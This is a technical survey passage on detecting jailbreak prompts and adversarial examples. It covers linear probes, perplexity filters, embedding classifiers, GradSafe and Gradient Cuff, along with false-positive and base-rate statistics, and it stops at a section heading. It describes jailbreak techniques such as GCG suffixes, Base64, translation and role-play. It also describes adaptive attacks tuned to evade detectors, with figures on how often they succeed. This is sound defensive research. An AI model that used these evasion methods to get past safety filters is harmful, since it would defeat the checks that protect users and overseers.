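# Detecting adversarial and jailbreak inputs: linear separation in feature space and neighbourhoods on the data manifold

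## What a detector has to separate, and how its success is measured

Some people design inputs to make a machine-learning model fail. A detector tries to catch these inputs before the model acts on them. It computes a score from the input or from the model's internal activations, and compares the score with a threshold. The system then blocks, refuses or further checks any input that scores above the threshold. Much of the early research was on image classifiers, while recent work is mostly on large language models.

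### Adversarial examples and jailbreak prompts

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually slightly, so that a model misclassifies it. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods*, show a photograph of a bagel that a neural network labels a piano after a change too small for people to notice. The attacker finds such a change by search. Given a clean image x₀ with correct label y₀ and a model with parameters θ, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that solves

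maximise L(θ, x₀ + δ, y₀) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where L is the model's classification loss (high when the model is wrong) and ε caps the change to any single pixel. If the attacker can read the model's parameters, gradients point the way: each step moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss, then pulls the result back inside the ε limit.

A jailbreak prompt presents a harmful request in a way designed to make a safety-trained language model answer it instead of refusing. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, sort these attacks by the weakness they exploit. Some exploit the conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse, for example by demanding that the answer begin with an enthusiastic yes. Others put the request in a form that appeared in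 the model's general training but hardly at all in its safety training, such as Base64 encoding. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested detectors on twelve families of jailbreak, including strings of odd characters found by optimisation, translation into Zulu, requests split into innocent-looking parts, and persuasive paraphrases written by another language model.

Image attacks and jailbreaks differ mainly in what limits the attacker. The usual image attack lies within a known distance of some clean image and leaves the correct label unchanged, so a detector can look for small displacements. A jailbreak prompt doesn't have to stay close to any reference prompt. The attacker can write as much text as the model accepts, provided the text still conveys the harmful request and the model answers it, and a Zulu version need not share a single word with the English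 one. The outcome of a jailbreak is also harder to judge, because someone has to decide whether the model's answer does harm, whereas a wrong image label is plainly wrong. Tehabsim and colleagues checked by hand the labels of two widely used harm evaluations, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, and found that the labels did not reliably track actionable harm. They therefore count the attack prompts detected and make no claim about harmful outputs prevented.

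### Four kinds of prompt

A detector in front of a chatbot meets harmless prompts as well as attacks, and some of the harmless ones look bad.

| Kind of prompt | Example | Right decision |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | "What is the difference between hardwood and softwood?" | Pass |
| Pseudo-malicious | "How to kill a Python process" | Pass |
| Plain harmful | An open request for ways to get firearms illegally | Flag |
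| Jailbreak | The same request inside a role-play, in translation, or followed by an optimised string | Flag |

Pseudo-malicious prompts use the vocabulary of harmful requests to ask for something innocent, while jailbreak prompts have a harmful aim but may use none of that vocabulary. A detector that relies on alarming words will therefore tend to flag the innocent prompts and miss the jailbreaks. A detector that relies on signs of disguise can also flag harmless requests, because people use role-play and odd formatting for those too. *BELLS-O* (2026), an evaluation of commercial and open safety filters, counted such requests as benign, and every dedicated jailbreak detector it compared flagged more than 25% of them on average.

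In some cases, the text alone does not determine whether a request is harmful. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a shop owner who asks about common shoplifting methods to watch for them. A thief could send the same text. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, writes the correct label as H = h(T, I, C), a function of the text T, the intent I and the context C, where context includes whether the person has authorisation. A detector that uses only T, or only hidden states computed from T, has to guess the intent and context.

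### Two kinds of rule

Before applying any rule, a detector turns the input x into a vector φ(x) of d numbers, called the representation of x. The representation may be the raw pixels, a gradient, or a hidden state, which is the vector of activations that a network computes at a given layer for an image or a token (a word or part of one). Llama-2-7B, a language model common in this research, has hidden states of 4,096 numbers.

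A linear rule flags x if

w · φ(x) + b > 0

where w is a vector of d weights and b a constant called the bias. The points at which the sum equals zero form a hyperplane, a flat boundary with one dimension fewer than the space around it, and w is the direction perpendicular to it. If a hyperplane puts all the benign points on one side and all the hostile points on the other, the two sets are linearly separable. Developers commonly find w by logistic regression, which picks the weights that make the known labels most probable. A cruder method subtracts the average benign representation from the average harmful one and uses the difference as w. Small classifiers of this sort, when trained on the hidden states of a frozen model, go by the name of probes. The linear assumption also sits inside methods that never mention a hyperplane. A detector that flags any input whose representation points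 in nearly the same direction as a stored vector applies a linear rule once all the vectors have the same length.

Instead of using w, a neighbourhood rule keeps a bank of labelled examples, measures the distance from φ(x) to each of them, and takes the k closest. One version flags x if enough of these neighbours are hostile. Another stores only benign examples and flags x if the k-th nearest is too far away, so the developer doesn't need to collect attacks in advance. The boundary can curve to follow the data, but the detector's behaviour depends on what is in the bank, so the same code with a different bank is a different detector.

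Neighbourhood methods often rely on the manifold hypothesis, the assumption that natural data lie on or near a surface of far fewer dimensions than the space that holds them. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, illustrate this with handwritten digits. A "2" remains a "2" when shifted or slightly bent, so images of "2" vary along a limited number of directions, while arbitrary pixel values give noise. If the hypothesis holds, the nearest stored examples indicate the local shape of the surface, and an input off the surface should lie at unusual distances from its neighbours.

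The manifold hypothesis remains an assumption, and Häberle and Bölcskei treat it as one of several candidates, alongside unions of flat subspaces. Detectors also need hostile inputs to lie off the surface or in a distinct part of it, which the hypothesis does not imply. A fluent jailbreak prompt, for example, is ordinary text and need not lie anywhere unusual.

### Why separating the training set proves little

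In high dimensions, a plot in which a line divides the benign examples from the hostile ones may be very weak evidence that the representation encodes hostility. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 how many of the possible two-class labellings of a set of points a hyperplane can separate. His theorem requires the points to be in general position, which rules out coincidences such as three points on one line.

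A linear classifier can perfectly separate up to d + 1 points in general position for any assignment of labels, even a random one. Appending a 1 to each representation turns the bias b into one more weight and gives vectors with d + 1 entries. These vectors are linearly independent, so a system of linear equations with them as rows has a solution for any right-hand side. Setting the right-hand side to +1 for points labelled hostile and −1 for points labelled benign, then solving for the weights, gives a perfect separator. A thousand prompts represented by 4,096-dimensional hidden states are well below the limit of 4,097 points.

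For larger sets, Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof by adding one point at a time. Take hyperplanes through the origin in N dimensions and let C(p, N) be the number of separable labellings of p points. When a new point arrives, some of the old labellings have a separating hyperplane that passes through it. Tilting that hyperplane slightly puts the new point on either side, so each of these labellings becomes two. There are C(p, N − 1) of them, because forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension. The other labellings fix the side of the new point and stay single. Hence

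C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1)

and repeating the step gives

C(p, N) = 2 × [the sum of "p − 1 choose i" for i from 0 to N − 1].

When p ≤ N, this count equals 2ᵖ, so a hyperplane can realise every labelling. When p = 2N, it can realise exactly half of them. With a bias term, N is d + 1, so a 4,096-dimensional hidden state reaches the halfway point at 8,194 points. The fraction drops abruptly around there, from practically all labellings of 7,500 points to practically none of 9,000.

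So a small training set does not determine the label of the next prompt. If a new prompt is added to 1,000 labelled ones, with all the points in general position, the 1,001 points are separable whether the new prompt is labelled hostile or benign. Two separators can therefore fit the original 1,000 perfectly and classify the new prompt differently. Which one is found depends on the fitting procedure, which may, for example, favour small weights. This often works well, but a perfect fit to the training set cannot show whether the chosen separator classifies new prompts correctly.

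Real hidden states complicate the argument. Häberle and Bölcskei point out that data concentrated on low-dimensional structures are usually not in general position, and that fewer of their labellings are then separable. If 1,000 hidden states spanned only 300 dimensions, a hyperplane could realise almost none of their random labellings, so a clean split under the true labels would be unlikely to arise by chance. It would still not identify the feature behind the split, which might be prompt length or the style of one dataset. Accuracy on stored examples is no more informative for neighbourhood rules. Each stored example is its own nearest neighbour at distance zero, so a one-neighbour rule scores 100% on its own bank under any labelling, unless the bank holds duplicates with different labels.

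Only results on data that the developer kept out of training count as evidence. A further check estimates how much of its accuracy a probe could have reached without help from the representation. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, a study of probes for grammatical properties, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word type a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising words, so they subtracted its accuracy on the control task from its accuracy on the real task and called the difference selectivity. Shuffling labels example by example is a weaker control. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes for a three-way task fell to an average accuracy of 0.332 under shuffled labels, which is chance. This result is evidence against leakage between training and test data, but it does not show which real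 feature the probe picked up.

### Rates, thresholds and rare attacks

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of hostile inputs that a detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that it flags. Lowering the score threshold for flagging an input raises both rates, so neither means much alone. AUROC, the area under the curve of TPR against FPR, summarizes performance across all thresholds in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen hostile input scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level.

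Two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at a low FPR. Suppose detector A scores 90% of attacks above every benign prompt and the other 10% below every benign prompt. Detector B scores 10% of benign prompts above every attack and the other 90% below every attack. Both have an AUROC of 0.90, but at an FPR of 5%, A catches 90% of attacks and B catches none.

In this literature, calibration means choosing the threshold. The developer fixes a false-positive budget α, scores a set of benign prompts, and places the threshold so that a share α of them lies above it. With 200 calibration prompts and a budget of 1%, the two highest scores determine the threshold. The budget also holds only for traffic that resembles the calibration set. Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated one detector to a 5% false-positive rate on curated instructions and measured 23.6% on prompts from real users.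 Measuring a low rate also takes many prompts. A detector with no false positives on 250 benign prompts could still have a true rate as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence.

How low the FPR has to go depends on how rare attacks are. Take 100,000 prompts of which 100 are attacks, and a detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%. It catches 95 attacks. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 benign prompts, which makes 4,995 false alarms. Of its 5,090 flags, about 2% are right. In general, if π is the share of attacks in the traffic, the share of flags that are right, known as precision, is

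precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR).

The next table keeps the TPR at 95%, which is generous, since a stricter threshold normally costs some detections.

| FPR | False alarms per 100,000 prompts | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 999 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 90% |

Test sets with equal numbers of attacks and benign prompts, like those of Zhang and colleagues, do not show this effect. On such a set, 95% of the flags raised by the detector in the example would be correct. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) measures the effect for prompt injection, a related attack that hides instructions in the material a model reads. The precision of its best fine-tuned detector is 0.893 when one input in ten is an attack, but falls to 0.070 when one in a thousand is. AUROC stays the same because it does not depend on how common attacks are.

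No one knows the true share of attacks in most deployments, and the acceptable number of false alarms depends on what a flag triggers. A false alarm that sends a prompt to a second, slower check does much less harm than one that refuses a paying user. *PromptShield* (2025) argues that no model provider would happily deploy a detector that wrongly blocks 3% of harmless use, and *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) reports TPR at FPRs as low as 0.1%. Many papers on detectors still report only AUROC, or TPR at an FPR of 5%. Those figures are useful for comparing methods, but they are far from enough to show that a method could run on live traffic.

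### New datasets, alarming words and adaptive attackers

Good results on held-out prompts can be misleading if those prompts come from the same collections as the training prompts. Many collections are entirely hostile or entirely benign, so a detector can label a prompt correctly just by recognising which collection it came from. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tests for this by training on all the datasets but one, scoring the detector on the one left out, and repeating this for each dataset. A linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation to 0.912 under this test. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a detector was trained on and the data it is used on. A left-out dataset is a mild form of it, since researchers assembled that dataset too.

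Pseudo-malicious prompts need their own false positive rate, because a detector can have a low rate on everyday questions and a high one on questions about killing computer processes. The mix of harmless inputs also changes precision. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) found that when attacks made up 2% of traffic, one detector's precision was 0.117 when the harmless inputs were ordinary and 0.039 when they were chosen to be difficult.

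Most experiments on prompts draw on a few public benchmarks:

- AdvBench has 520 harmful requests, nearly all stated openly, and many researchers use them as the raw material for jailbreaks.
- HarmBench is a broader collection of harmful behaviours with a standard procedure for comparing attacks and defences.
- JailbreakBench pairs 100 harmful behaviours with 100 benign ones on matching themes and keeps a public store of jailbreak prompts.
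- XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts written to look unsafe, with a contrasting set of unsafe ones.
- OR-Bench is a much larger collection of harmless prompts that safety-trained models tend to refuse.

None of these fixed lists can stand in for an attacker who knows the detector. In an adaptive attack the attacker optimises against the model and the detector together. Zhang and colleagues write the objective as

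L = (1 − λ)·L_adv + λ·L_evasion

where L_adv is low when the model starts to comply, L_evasion is low when the detector's score looks benign, and λ sets the balance between them. Detectors have a poor history here. Li and colleagues recount that Carlini and Wagner's attack of 2017 bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial images. Fomin cites Nasr and colleagues (2025), whose adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

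A prompt designed to evade the detector may be less effective against the model. Zhang and colleagues therefore multiply the attack's success rate by 1 − TPR, the share of attacks that the detector misses. The product is the chance that an attack both works and escapes detection, provided the detector misses successful attacks as often as failed ones. If an attack succeeds 80% of the time against a detector with a TPR of 95%, 4% of attempts work undetected. If an adaptive version succeeds only 60% of the time but cuts the TPR to 10%, that share rises to 54%.

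## Separation in the raw input: perplexity, text embeddings and pixel noise

The detectors that use the least compute don't need access to the model they protect. They compute φ(x) from the text or pixels alone, sometimes using a second, smaller model, so a developer can put them in front of any chatbot, including one whose weights are secret.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to some language model. For a prompt x of t tokens,

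PPL(x) = exp( −(1/t) · [the sum of log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) for i from 1 to t] )

where p is the probability that the language model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity filter flags x if this number exceeds a threshold. It is a linear rule in one dimension, where the hyperplane is just a point on a line.

Here are two invented sequences of four tokens, with invented probabilities:

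| Sequence | Token probabilities | Mean log-probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The soup was cold" | 0.2, 0.1, 0.25, 0.2 | −1.73 | 5.6 |
| "soup ]( revert similarly" | 0.001, 0.0001, 0.0005, 0.0002 | −8.06 | about 3,160 |

A perplexity of 3,160 means that the language model typically gave the token that actually came next a chance of about 1 in 3,160.

The perplexity filter mainly targets GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), a suffix attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2023. GCG appends 20 exclamation marks to a harmful request, then uses gradients to guide token swaps in this suffix until the target model starts to comply. The objective doesn't reward readable text, so the suffix usually ends up as gibberish with very high perplexity. Role-play jailbreaks, however, use ordinary sentences, so their perplexity is about the same as that of other prose.

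Averaging perplexity over the whole prompt can hide an adversarial suffix. If a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 3,000 follows a 20-token request with a perplexity of 20, the prompt scores about 245. If the same suffix follows 180 tokens of ordinary text, also with a perplexity of 20, the prompt scores about 33. A windowed filter avoids this by computing the perplexity of each short run of tokens, often ten, and using the highest value.

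### Recent tests of perplexity filters

Perplexity still detects optimised gibberish well. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) compared real user queries with 128 "fingerprints", strings that a model's owner plants to recognise the model later. Perplexity under a small Llama model almost perfectly separated the real queries from these fingerprints, which were generated with a GCG-based method. *LatentBreak* (2025) found that a windowed perplexity filter with a false positive rate of 0.5% stopped nearly all suffix attacks but let through many prompts from a fluent attack.

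The results on fluent jailbreaks are much worse. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) collected 100 jailbreak prompts, including role-plays and hypothetical scenarios, from more than 40 public sources and ran them against six open-weight models. They tried a windowed filter at five thresholds, which gave 3,000 records. The filter flagged none of them, and 346 were successful jailbreaks.

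This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the 3,000 records come from only 100 prompts, and a prompt that passes the strictest threshold will also pass the other four. Pratap and colleagues also define the attacks they study as fluent text with ordinary perplexity, which made a result near zero almost inevitable. They did not measure false positives on benign prompts. Some of their other figures are puzzling, because a filter that never flags a prompt cannot change a model's answers. Yet attacks on Phi-4 succeeded 24% of the time without the filter and 11% with it, while attacks on Gemma 4 went from 0% to 5%. The paper also mentions 803 records "filtered through" a token-ratio heuristic, which might explain the fall for Phi-4 but not the rise for Gemma 4.

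Hostile text can even be more fluent than harmless text. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) tested whether perplexity can detect documents that an attacker plants in a collection from which a language model retrieves information. The AUROC was 0.548 on one dataset and 0.760 on another. On a third, a set of financial texts, it was 0.197, far below chance, because the planted documents had an average perplexity of 11.4 and the clean ones 20.1. Flagging low perplexity instead of high would help on the financial texts but hurt on the other two datasets. On the first dataset, the planted documents clustered tightly around 12.2 while the clean ones were spread widely, so no single threshold can separate them well.

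A perplexity threshold also applies only to the language model that computed the scores. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that perplexities from different models are not comparable, and proposes scores based on counts of short word sequences instead. It also describes low perplexity as a de facto constraint on attackers, because many defences check perplexity.

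### The experiments of 2023

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2, a small and by then old model, to measure the perplexity of about 175,000 benign prompts from seven sources, 1,407 attack prompts they generated with GCG, and 79 jailbreaks written by people. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, and all were above 200 except those whose suffix was still the initial row of exclamation marks.

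The problem was that some benign prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Code, mathematics, misspellings and languages other than English all raised the score, and many of the worst cases were single words or short phrases, where one unlikely token dominates the average. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), one extra letter raises GPT-2's perplexity from 137 for "This film is good" to 1,045 for "This film is goodd".

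GCG prompts are never that short, because each consists of a full request plus a long suffix. Alon and Kamfonas therefore added token count to perplexity as a second feature and trained LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees, on both. Each tree splits the data at thresholds on these features. The resulting stepped boundary can enclose the long, improbable prompts and leave the short ones outside.

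They measured success by the F2 score, which penalises a missed attack four times as heavily as a false alarm:

F2 = 5·TP / (5·TP + 4·FN + FP)

where TP is the number of attacks caught, FN the number missed and FP the number of false alarms.

| Rule | F2, all attacks | F2, without human-written jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
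| LightGBM on perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

Using the formula, we can roughly estimate that a threshold of 400 raised around 250 false alarms on the test set's 26,000 or so benign prompts, while LightGBM raised about one. The threshold caught practically every suffix attack. LightGBM caught 355 of the 359 suffix attacks in the test set but none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks. LightGBM's false-alarm rate is excellent, but the benign test prompts came from the same seven sources as the training prompts, and all the suffix attacks came from one algorithm with its default suffix length.

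Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, instead set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in AdvBench, so that all of those requests passed and only the added suffix could trigger the filter. At most 1% of the GCG prompts passed the filter on any of five models. On ordinary instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark, the plain filter flagged 6.3% and the windowed one 8.9%. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, only about 1% of the windowed filter's flags would be correct, even if it caught every attack. The windowed filter flagged 2.5% of the instructions when ChatGLM computed the perplexity and 16% when Guanaco did, so the rate depended heavily on the choice of model.

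Jain and colleagues then let the attacker optimise against the filter by adding a perplexity term to the attack's loss, with a weight α. At α = 0.1, nearly all attacks passed the plain filter and about 20% passed the windowed one. But the attack had become about as effective as no suffix at all, because the optimiser could not find text that was both fluent and able to break the model. Shorter suffixes did better:

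| Suffix length | Attack success | Passes the windowed filter | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 32% | 17% | 5% |
| 10 tokens | 52% | 32% | 17% |
| 5 tokens | 34% | 27% | 9% |

As before, the product estimates the share of attempts that work undetected. Jain and colleagues concluded only that the filter held up against the optimisers then available. Fluent attacks avoid this difficulty by searching among readable prompts from the start.

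### Classifiers on text embeddings

Unlike perplexity, a text embedding represents what a prompt means. An embedding model turns each text into a fixed-length vector and places texts with similar meanings close together, usually so that a search engine can find relevant passages. Training an ordinary classifier on these vectors can produce a jailbreak detector. *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* (Galinkin and Sablotny, 2024) describes such a detector, built at NVIDIA under the name NeMoGuard.

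NVIDIA's detector is still used as a baseline, although it is not always tested fairly. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) includes it in a comparison of defences, and one of the paper's two jailbreak test sets is DAN, a collection of prompts that people had shared online. Most of the jailbreaks NVIDIA trained the detector on also came from DAN, so a high score on that test set could just reflect overlap with the training data.

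Galinkin and Sablotny combined DAN with two smaller collections and removed duplicates, which left 1,580 jailbreaks and 15,505 other prompts. They held back 20% for testing. They embedded each whole prompt with one of four models and tried several classifiers. The best combination used Snowflake's embedding model, which represents each prompt as 768 numbers, and a random forest of 100 decision trees. Each tree learns from a random sample of the prompts and considers random subsets of the 768 numbers, and the forest combines the trees' predictions.

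They also tried a neighbourhood rule that compares each prompt with its nearest training prompts, measuring distance by the angle between embeddings. With a single neighbour and NVIDIA's own embedding model, it missed 12% of jailbreaks and flagged 3.1% of benign prompts. A neural network that learned a boundary from the same embeddings performed almost equally well, missing 13% of jailbreaks and flagging 2.4% of benign prompts.

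The results for the random forest depend strongly on the test set. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate.

| Test set | F1 | Benign prompts flagged | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out part of the training collections | 0.83 | 0.9% | 22% |
| JailbreakHub | 0.96 | 0.4% | 4% |
| ToxicChat | 0.28 | 0.2% | 81% |

Galinkin and Sablotny call JailbreakHub the most realistic of the three, but it comes from the same work by Shen and colleagues as DAN, and Galinkin and Sablotny don't report checking for prompts that appear in both. The detector missed far fewer jailbreaks in JailbreakHub than in the held-out part of its own data, which would be odd if JailbreakHub were an independent test set. It could be explained by JailbreakHub containing many of the training prompts.

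ToxicChat consists of real conversations between users and a chatbot, and is the closest of the three to a test on new data. The detector missed four out of five jailbreaks. This may be partly because the threshold was too high, since the detector flagged hardly any benign prompts and a lower threshold would have caught more jailbreaks. The paper doesn't report an AUROC, which would show how much the threshold mattered. A second random forest, on a different embedding model, missed only 30% of the ToxicChat jailbreaks but flagged 4.6% of the benign prompts. PromptGuard, a language model that Meta fine-tuned to detect attacks, beat both forests on ToxicChat with an F1 of 0.53, but did worse than both on JailbreakHub with 0.30. Because rankings can reverse between datasets, there is good reason to test detectors on whole datasets left out of training, as Fomin does.

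### A theorem about pixel noise

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks*, studied the noise that an attacker adds to an image, separately from the image itself. They proved that a hyperplane can sort these noises by the class of the image each was made for.

The proof concerns a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = a · σ(Wx)

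where x has d pixel values, W and a are random weights, and σ sets negative numbers to zero. There are m hidden units and two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. The attacker takes one step in the direction that raises the loss, so the noise is

r = −c · y · ∇f(x)

with c a positive number that depends on the image. The theorem states that for v = −Wᵀa, the product y(v · r) is positive for every image in the dataset, with a probability that approaches 1 as d and m grow.

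Substituting r gives y(v · r) = c · (Wᵀa · ∇f(x)), because y² = 1. The vector Wᵀa is a weighted sum over all the hidden units. The gradient ∇f(x) is the same sum over only the units active on x, about half of them in a random network. The inner product of the two vectors is therefore close to ½, with fluctuations that shrink as d and m grow. All the gradients thus point partly in the direction of Wᵀa, and the label determines whether the noise points along that direction or against it.

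A second theorem extends the result to very wide networks whose weights stay near their random starting values during training. In experiments on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, a linear classifier fitted the noises perfectly when the network had learned slowly, and did well on noises from new images. By Cover's count, 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each are far too many for a perfect fit to occur by chance. With faster training or multi-step attacks, the fit was no longer perfect, but the noises were still easier to classify than the images.

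The hyperplane separates the noise for one class from the noise for the other, not attacked images from clean ones. Since v · r is positive for images labelled +1 and negative for those labelled −1, an attack moves the two classes in opposite directions along v, whereas a detector needs all attacked images on the same side. A detector also receives only the sum x + ηr, where x is the original image and η is the step size, and it can't subtract x because it doesn't have the original. For steps of ordinary size, the component of x along v is about as large as that of the noise.

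Zhang, Yu and colleagues prove a corollary about the sum of a clean image and its noise. If the number of dimensions d is much larger than the number of images n, they can choose a direction perpendicular to all the clean images, so that only the noise affects the result. This direction still sorts attacked images by class. By Cover's count, separability alone would be unsurprising with that many dimensions. When d is not larger than n, such a direction may not exist. They acknowledge that they have no straightforward way to use the phenomenon for defence.

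## Separation in gradients: GradSafe and Gradient Cuff

GradSafe and Gradient Cuff, two jailbreak detectors from 2024, use gradients of the guarded model, unlike perplexity filters and embedding classifiers. GradSafe measures how a loss would change with the model's parameters, so it needs all the weights. Gradient Cuff measures how the chance of a refusal changes when the prompt's input vectors move slightly, so it needs access only to the model's embedding layer and replies. Customers of a closed model therefore can't run either detector on it, though the company that owns the model can.

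### How GradSafe works

Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *GradSafe*, pair each prompt x with the reply "Sure", whatever the model would really have answered, and compute the loss

L(x) = −log p("Sure" | x)

where p is the probability that the model gives to this reply. The gradient of L with respect to the parameters shows which parameters would have to change, and in which direction, to make "Sure" more likely. A safety-trained model tends to refuse a harmful request, so making "Sure" more likely there means undoing some of the safety training. Xie and colleagues conjectured that this would involve the same parameters for all sorts of harmful prompts, and that harmless prompts would produce different gradients on those parameters.

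They looked for these parameters with only four reference prompts. The two harmful ones were a request for fake news about China and a role-play jailbreak that asks for a pornographic story. The two harmless ones asked for a cake recipe and a story about pets. Since the gradient for Llama-2-7B has billions of entries, they cut each of its matrices into rows and columns, about 2.5 million slices in all, and tested every slice separately:

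1. Average the two harmful prompts' gradients on the slice. This average is the reference r.
2. Compute the cosine between r and each of the four prompts' gradients. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.
3. Subtract the mean cosine of the harmless prompts from that of the harmful prompts, and keep the slice if the gap exceeds 1.

Here are three slices with invented values:

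| Slice | Mean cosine, harmful | Mean cosine, harmless | Gap | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | −0.30 | 1.20 | Yes |
| B | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | No |
| C | 0.71 | −0.05 | 0.76 | No |

No cosine exceeds 1, so a gap above 1 requires the harmless gradients to point away from the reference on average. The condition has to be strict because r is an average of the same harmful gradients that step 2 compares with it. Even if the two harmful gradients in slice C were perpendicular, each would have a cosine of 0.71 with their average, assuming equal lengths.

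On Llama-2-7B, 11.8% of the rows and 3.5% of the columns passed, leaving roughly 200,000 slices. For a new prompt, GradSafe computes the gradient of L on these slices, takes the cosine between that gradient and r on each slice, and flags the prompt if the mean cosine exceeds 0.25. Once each slice is scaled to length one, the rule is linear, with the reference slices as its weights.

A second version, GradSafe-Adapt, uses the cosines as features for logistic regression instead of averaging them, and is trained on labelled prompts from the intended setting. It has about 200,000 features and only about 5,000 training prompts, so a perfect fit to the training set would mean little.

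### GradSafe's results in 2024

Xie and colleagues tested GradSafe on ToxicChat and XSTest. Their main measure was AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against true positive rate. Unlike AUROC, AUPRC depends on the share of hostile prompts in the test set. Random scores give an AUPRC about equal to that share, which is 0.44 on XSTest.

| Detector | AUPRC, ToxicChat | AUPRC, XSTest |
|---|---|---|
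| GradSafe, four reference prompts | 0.755 | 0.936 |
| Llama Guard | 0.635 | 0.889 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.604 | 0.779 |
| Perspective API | 0.487 | 0.713 |

GradSafe used only four prompts and no fine-tuning, yet it beat Llama Guard, a version of Llama-2-7B that Meta fine-tuned on about 10,000 prompts and replies. GradSafe-Adapt scored 0.816 on ToxicChat. With a fifth of the training data, it did about as well as Llama Guard fine-tuned on all of it.

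Neither test was mainly about jailbreaks, though. The unsafe prompts in XSTest are plain harmful requests, and the ToxicChat labels that Xie and colleagues used mark toxicity. The scores are therefore only weak evidence about disguised requests, even though Xie and colleagues treat "unsafe" and "jailbreak" as synonyms. On XSTest, GradSafe caught 95% of the unsafe prompts with a precision of 0.856, which implies about 32 false alarms on the 250 pseudo-malicious prompts, a false positive rate of 13%.

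The choice of harmful reference prompts made some difference. Ten random draws of two from a pool of ten gave a mean AUPRC of 0.911 on XSTest, with a standard deviation of 0.042, while using all ten gave 0.932. Changing the harmless references had little effect. When Xie and colleagues replaced the reply "Sure" with "I'm sorry", the AUPRC fell only to 0.914, but the neutral reply "I" lowered it to 0.687. This fits their idea that the selected parameters are related to the choice between complying and refusing.

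GradSafe's AUPRC fell to 0.574 when it was run on the pretrained Llama-2 model, which has had no safety training. That model has had no other chat training either, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of safety training. It does show that GradSafe's performance depends heavily on the model whose gradients it uses.

### How Gradient Cuff works

A chatbot normally samples its replies at random, so it may refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it on the next. Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, define the refusal loss of a prompt as the probability that the model does not refuse it. They estimate it by sampling N replies and counting those that contain a phrase such as "I cannot" or "Sorry":

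f(x) = 1 − (number of refusals) / N

Gradient Cuff used N = 10. Its first check flags x if f(x) is below 0.5, which means the model refused more than half the time.

A successful jailbreak usually passes this check, because the model answers it. The second check relies on how sharply the refusal loss changes around a prompt. When Hu and colleagues plotted this loss, it changed much more sharply around GCG prompts than around benign ones. A plausible reason is that a GCG suffix works only as an exact combination of tokens, so even a slight change brings the refusal back.

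The exact gradient of f isn't available, since f comes from counting key phrases in sampled text. Gradient Cuff estimates it by trial. It draws a random vector u with as many entries as a token's embedding, adds a small multiple μu to the embedding of every token in the prompt, and samples ten more replies. With P such vectors, the estimate is

g(x) = the sum of [ (f(x + μuᵢ) − f(x)) / μ ] · uᵢ for i from 1 to P

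and the second check flags x if the length of g(x), its norm, exceeds a threshold. Hu and colleagues used P = 10 and μ = 0.02, and set the threshold on benign prompts so that the two checks together flagged at most 5% of them. Each prompt that passes the first check takes N(P + 1) = 110 sampled replies. Generating replies in batches shortens the wait considerably: in one test, ten times as many queries took only 1.3 times as long.

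Gradient Cuff examines a prompt x and ten perturbed copies of it, though the copies generally don't correspond to any real text. It is not a neighbourhood rule, because it keeps no bank of examples and never measures the distance from x to another prompt. Adding a hundred known jailbreaks close to x would change a neighbourhood rule's score but not Gradient Cuff's. A steep refusal loss is a property of the model's behaviour at x, and it can occur in a region full of ordinary prompts or in an empty one.

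### How much of the gradient is sampling noise

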